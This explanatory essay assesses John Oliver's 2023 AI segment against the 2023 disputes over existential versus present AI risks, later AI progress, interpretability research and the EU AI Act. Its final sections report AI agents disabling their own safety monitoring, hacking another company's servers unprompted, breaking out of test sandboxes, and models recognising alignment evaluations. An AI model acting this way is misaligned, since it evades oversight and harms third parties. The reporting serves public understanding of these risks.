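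People who credit Oliver with influencing policy usually cite net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In June 2014 he asked viewers to send comments to the Federal Communications Commission, which was then deciding on net neutrality rules. The agency's website struggled under heavy traffic, and in February 2015 the agency adopted strict rules. Journalists called this the "John Oliver effect". It is hard to tell how much he contributed, because internet companies, campaign groups and President Obama were also pushing for strict rules.

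The 2014 case transfers poorly to AI because viewers then had something to do. Pipaleshwar borrows the term "comic recruitment" from the communication scholar Amy Becker to describe how Oliver uses humour to get people to take an easy step, such as voting, donating or signing a petition. In November 2023 he campaigned for the pūteketeke, a grebe, in New Zealand's Bird of the Century vote, and it won. The AI segment offered no such step. Oliver named no agency, bill or petition, and Europeans were still writing the law he praised.

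### The letters of 2023

Within weeks of the broadcast, a dispute broke out over which AI risks come first, a question to which Oliver had given only one sentence. The timing is the only known connection between the segment and the dispute.

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Its reasons included propaganda and lost jobs, as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The letter now has 31,810 listed signatures, including Elon Musk's.

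The first work the letter cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March that they agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their position, as summarized in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from Gebru's institute, DAIR, is that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy the systems. Mitchell was blunter in an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of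 us don't have."

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among the institute's concerns, called the two kinds of risk "not mutually exclusive challenges", and noted that FLI had supported the EU's AI Act.

The critics were right about the pause but less fair about the rest of the letter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the letter proposed nothing to reduce the harms of existing AI, as Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reports. The letter does ask for audits, watermarks and legal liability. But staff at the Future of Life Institute confirmed that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market, which means companies could have kept using every résumé screener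 in Oliver's segment.

The signatories were also less preoccupied with doom than the dispute implied. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course project, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and heard from 37. A large majority of those who replied did not expect an apocalypse, and hardly any thought that a pause would happen. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that signing was poor evidence of what someone feared most.

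On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed the single sentence, which called for giving the risk of extinction from AI the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Bender replied on Twitter that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies would keep improving a technology they feared so much.

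That is a good question for a chief executive, but it doesn't refute the argument, because many of the people making the argument did not run AI companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Senate that July that the problem was one of control, or how people can keep power over systems that eventually become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

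Bender gave the opposing view to two House subcommittees on 18 October. *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (Bender, 2023) called talk of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that such talk places the danger in the technology and so relieves the people who build and use it of responsibility. It also draws attention to imaginary events and away from real ones, she said, including discrimination in housing and hiring, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and cuts to social services.

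Her best point is about responsibility. But she described existential risk as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us", which is easier to dismiss than Russell's problem. A system could escape control without feelings or malice, by being very good at pursuing something its makers did not intend. Oliver had encouraged the same confusion in February with his aside about self-awareness.

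### Which risks come first

The case for starting with present harms depends on scarcity. Legislators can hold only so many hearings and regulators have only so many staff, so time spent on a hypothetical disaster can't be spent on people whom software has already injured. Those people can testify about what happened to them, and remedies for present harms are easier to check. The improvements that followed Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, for instance, were easy to measure, but nobody can measure in that way whether a policy has made extinction less likely. In a 2023 statement, more than 250 members of the research community around FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, argued that years of research had already produced tools for designing and auditing AI systems and asked policymakers to use them.

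The philosopher Huw Price put the opposite case well. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. The arithmetic is simple. If a disaster would cost $L$ and has probability $p$, a precaution that would prevent it at cost $C$ is worth taking, on average, when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

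The bar $C/L$ falls as $L$ grows. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of a warning that came in time. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing seven people. Acting only after a visible disaster would have been too late to save them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

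Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has built the AI systems that Russell fears. The probabilities for AI are experts' guesses. An obvious objection is that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. That estimate is enough to show that the risk deserves serious work, but it doesn't show how much work or which precautions would help, and it doesn't justify neglecting cases like Derek Mobley's.

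Price's own conclusion is that good regulation has to deal with both. What people asked for in 2023 partly supports this.

| Demand | Oliver, February | Pause letter, March | Bender, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny of systems | Explanations, by compulsion if necessary | Outside audits and certification | Published details of training data and performance |
| Ways to recognise AI-made media | – | Watermarks | Disclosure |
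| Someone answerable for harm | – | Legal liability | Clear accountability |
| Redress for people affected | – | – | Yes |
| Limits on training stronger systems | – | Six-month pause, tracking of computing power | – |
| Public research money | – | Technical safety | Humanities and social sciences |

Audits and liability would serve both camps. Companies could comply with Bender's version of scrutiny without solving the black box problem, which gives it an advantage over Oliver's. The camps' interests differ more in the bottom half of the table. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from a register of large computing centres, and a right of appeal does not restrain a system that its makers can't control. The two camps also wanted research money for different fields.

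Oliver's position was more modest than either side's. He called present harms "more immediate", a claim about timing, and never argued that catastrophe was impossible or that people who feared it were acting in bad faith. Price's main target was a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such fears as fearmongering, and his criticism applies only in part to Oliver. But Oliver did rank the risks, and by Price's principle he should have given the larger one more than a sentence, because a later risk matters no less if preparing for it takes years.

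### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear about extinction should worry less about bias or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments during the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each person read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. All then rated various outcomes of AI.

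Headlines about extinction raised concern about it, with ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rising by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly held steady or rose slightly. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, so Oliver's ordering of the risks was close to the public's.

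In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, so they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by chance. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop (the estimate was 0.11 points higher), so chance is a reasonable explanation. Still, the article's title makes a firmer claim than its results section, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

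*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study doesn't prove that, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals felt just after reading a few headlines, while Bender and Mitchell were worried about what legislators, journalists and funders would do over months and years. Someone can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a Senate committee has to divide its time between them. Finding out whether one crowds out the other would require records of hearings, grants and enforcement cases. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself concluded only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

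Oliver's choice of material may have been more effective than warnings about extinction at interesting the public in AI policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They found that public concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health.

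## How its claims have held up to December 2026

### Narrow and general AI

Oliver's claim that all the AI in use was narrow was already doubtful in February 2023 and is now plainly out of date. He defined general AI as systems that behave intelligently across a range of mental tasks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November 2026, reports that in testing the AI company's newest model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

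Companies choose which of their results to highlight, so the Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth. It tests AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game design and video. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported a top score of 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

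By Oliver's definition, general AI has arrived. Many researchers use a stricter definition, which requires a system to do nearly all mental work as well as people do. A model that falls short on almost three in five freelance projects doesn't meet it.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof counts against Oliver's claim because Claude models also do the freelance work. Alone, it would be little evidence of generality, since a program that did nothing except mathematics might have found it.

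One critic thought in 2023 that Oliver had been too generous. *John Oliver's AI Rant Continues*, a review in Analytics India Magazine, cited the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who held that planning requires predicting the consequences of one's actions and that AI couldn't do this. An agent that finishes a freelance project has to do something very close to that kind of prediction.

Oliver also said that some scientists thought general AI was unlikely for a decade or longer. That was a fair report of expert opinion, and many experts expected a much longer wait. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) combined researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

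Some forecasters now expect general AI within a few years. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group has long expected fast progress, and its main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. But "a decade or longer" from the broadcast means 2033 at the earliest, so general AI could arrive several years later than the group expects and still come sooner than Oliver's scientists predicted.

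### "Stupid, in ways we can't always predict"

This line has held up much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees some coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

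The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The least consistent model fell to 18.6%, although it too could solve nearly every family on at least one attempt.

A user who sees one right answer learns that the model can do the task, and naturally expects it to do so again. Even for the best models, that expectation fails somewhere in about one family out of seven. It matters more in long jobs. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is

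$$p^n, \quad \text{for example} \quad 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step job correctly only about half the time, unless it noticed and fixed its errors.

Real mistakes are less random than that, which makes them easier to anticipate. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models work out changes in land from satellite images, asked each model 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 of them, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have been inconsistent on about 67. Most of its failures therefore recur on the same questions, so a careful company can find them by testing the model before relying on it. Weaker models are more erratic, and GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions.

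Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. The scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong.

Some apparent model errors come from flawed tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had six physics benchmarks re-graded by experts, who found flaws in all six, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the corrected questions in each set within four attempts. Oliver's word "stupid" no longer describes such a model well, though it still fails "in ways we can't always predict."

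### Looking inside the black box

In its review, Analytics India Magazine also objected that the black box problem "isn't entirely true". It cited Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, researchers who work on explaining medical AI. They look for the features of an input that affect the result and infer from them what the network is doing.

This works well for the skin-cancer program, because researchers can cover the ruler in a photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes. It would have helped much less with the Bing chatbot's declaration of love, because any earlier message in that long conversation could have contributed. Knowing which messages mattered also wouldn't explain how the network got from them to the declaration.

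Interpretability researchers now trace some of those inner steps. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable stand-in for one of the company's models, using parts that each respond to a recognisable idea, and followed which parts influenced which as the model answered. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated parts that represent Texas, and these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas parts with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that they had found a real step in the process.

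They also found a mechanism behind some hallucinations. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, and parts of the model that recognise familiar names switched this default off. If the model recognised a name but knew little about the person, the default could still switch off, and the model made up an answer. Nobody has traced the internal workings of the chatbot that invented a Belgian chemist for a reporter, but it may have lacked a strong enough default.

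These explanations are partial, and Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying ones for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable alternative. Its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the one, the method children learn, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

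Work from late 2026 suggests that the basic parts of AI models may be easier to read than most researchers had assumed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. But a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how huge numbers of them produced one decision. In October 2026, OpenAI still couldn't satisfactorily explain why its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

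Oliver demanded to know "exactly how and why" an AI system reached any answer. Researchers can now see some of what happens inside large models, but they still can't explain the models' answers that fully, and lawmakers have settled for less than he demanded.

### The rules he called a good start

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law kept the draft's basic plan of sorting AI by use and added duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the original draft had not covered.

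| Category | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | Not to use or sell them | February 2025 |
| High-risk systems: sensitive uses | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring | Strict requirements before sale | December 2027 (was August 2026) |
| High-risk systems: regulated products | Some medical devices and machinery | Strict requirements before sale | August 2028 (was August 2027) |
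| Uses that could deceive people | Chatbots, deepfakes | To tell people that AI is involved | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation; risk assessment for the most powerful | August 2025 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | – |

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check the training data for bias, document how the system works and make it keep logs automatically. People must be able to oversee and override the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. A tool that does only a minor preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. A program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

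These requirements address much of what went wrong in Oliver's hiring examples. A check of the training data could have caught Amazon's problem with the word "women's", and people suing over hiring software in the United States have struggled to get records like the required logs. But developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance and don't need an outside audit, which would probably not satisfy the attorney in Oliver's segment.

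The Act's right to an explanation is also narrower than what Oliver wanted. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects someone, they can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain its main elements and the role the system played. An employer could answer that its software gave an applicant a low score for lack of experience, and that a manager relied on the score. No one has to explain what happened inside the network, so companies can meet this duty.

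For now, this does little for a rejected applicant. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in 2026.

The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models went ahead. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, which the law's accompanying code of practice says include loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The EU's rules for the risks Oliver set aside therefore already apply, while its rules for the résumé screeners he worried about won't apply until almost five years after his broadcast.

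### Which risks comedians cover now

Oliver has continued to focus on the present harms of AI. His main story in June 2025 was AI slop, the cheap AI-made pictures and videos that fill social media because platforms pay people whose posts get attention. He worried that fakes deceive people, and also that people who know about fakes will stop believing real pictures.

In April 2026 Oliver turned to chatbots that people use as companions. The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots* describes his examples, including a man whose chatbot convinced him that he had invented a new form of mathematics, and a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot answered his questions about nooses. The chief executive of one companion app defended keeping its bots in character even in such conversations, saying that a hotline number would sound like "corporate speak". Oliver argued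 that companies had rushed these products to market, and that they tacitly admitted this by promising to fix them.

In 2023, Oliver joked about a chatbot's declaration of love for Kevin Roose as an example of the black box problem. He did not foresee that such declarations would themselves become a danger. But he did say that the worst consequences of new technology are often ones nobody has thought of, and this danger is a good example.

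None of Oliver's main stories up to the end of his 2026 season, on 15 November, was about AI causing extinction or escaping human control. *The Daily Show*, the satirical news programme where he used to work, devoted almost all its AI coverage that autumn to those risks. On 29 September President Trump had the heads of the largest AI companies sign a "morally binding" safety agreement at the White House. The host Jordan Klepper compared the meeting to the Last Supper "if everyone there believed they were the Son of God" (Welch, 2026, *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*). On 5 October Jon Stewart attacked the idea that AI companies would regulate themselves (The A.V. Club, 2026, *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction*). Oliver had made the same complaint about hiring software in 2023.

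Stewart's guest that night was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September. Coxon had said publicly that people in the industry acknowledge a real chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade. *'More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Austin, 2026) reports that Stewart asked Coxon when the danger had become clear to him. Coxon named an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and wondered whether only ten or fifteen insiders had spoken up. Many more had, including the leading AI scientists and heads of several AI companies who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

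Coxon is more credible than a chief executive with a product to sell. *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (Previty, 2026), an article on the gossip site RadarOnline, reports that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. His forecast could still be wrong though he is sincere, and the incident is better evidence than his opinion.

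In 2023 the case for existential risk rested almost entirely on arguments and experts' guesses. Since then, an AI system has escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's computers on its own, which undermines two of Oliver's reassurances. An agent is still "just generating text", but some of that text consists of commands that computers carry out, so it can do damage without being self-aware. Breaking into a server also takes skill, so this danger comes from AI being capable, whereas Oliver had said the problem wasn't that it was smart.

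The incident supports only part of the argument for catastrophe. It shows that agents can cause harm nobody asked for and get past the limits around them, but not that they could keep control against people trying to stop them, or that companies can't train the behaviour away. There are signs of progress on training it away. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software), Anthropic's Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, and in a separate British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96%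 of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Evidence of present harms has also grown, and some of it concerns deaths. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million of some 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots make things worse. Individual transcripts, like the one about nooses, show that a chatbot can respond terribly, but researchers still can't say how many deaths a better response would have prevented.
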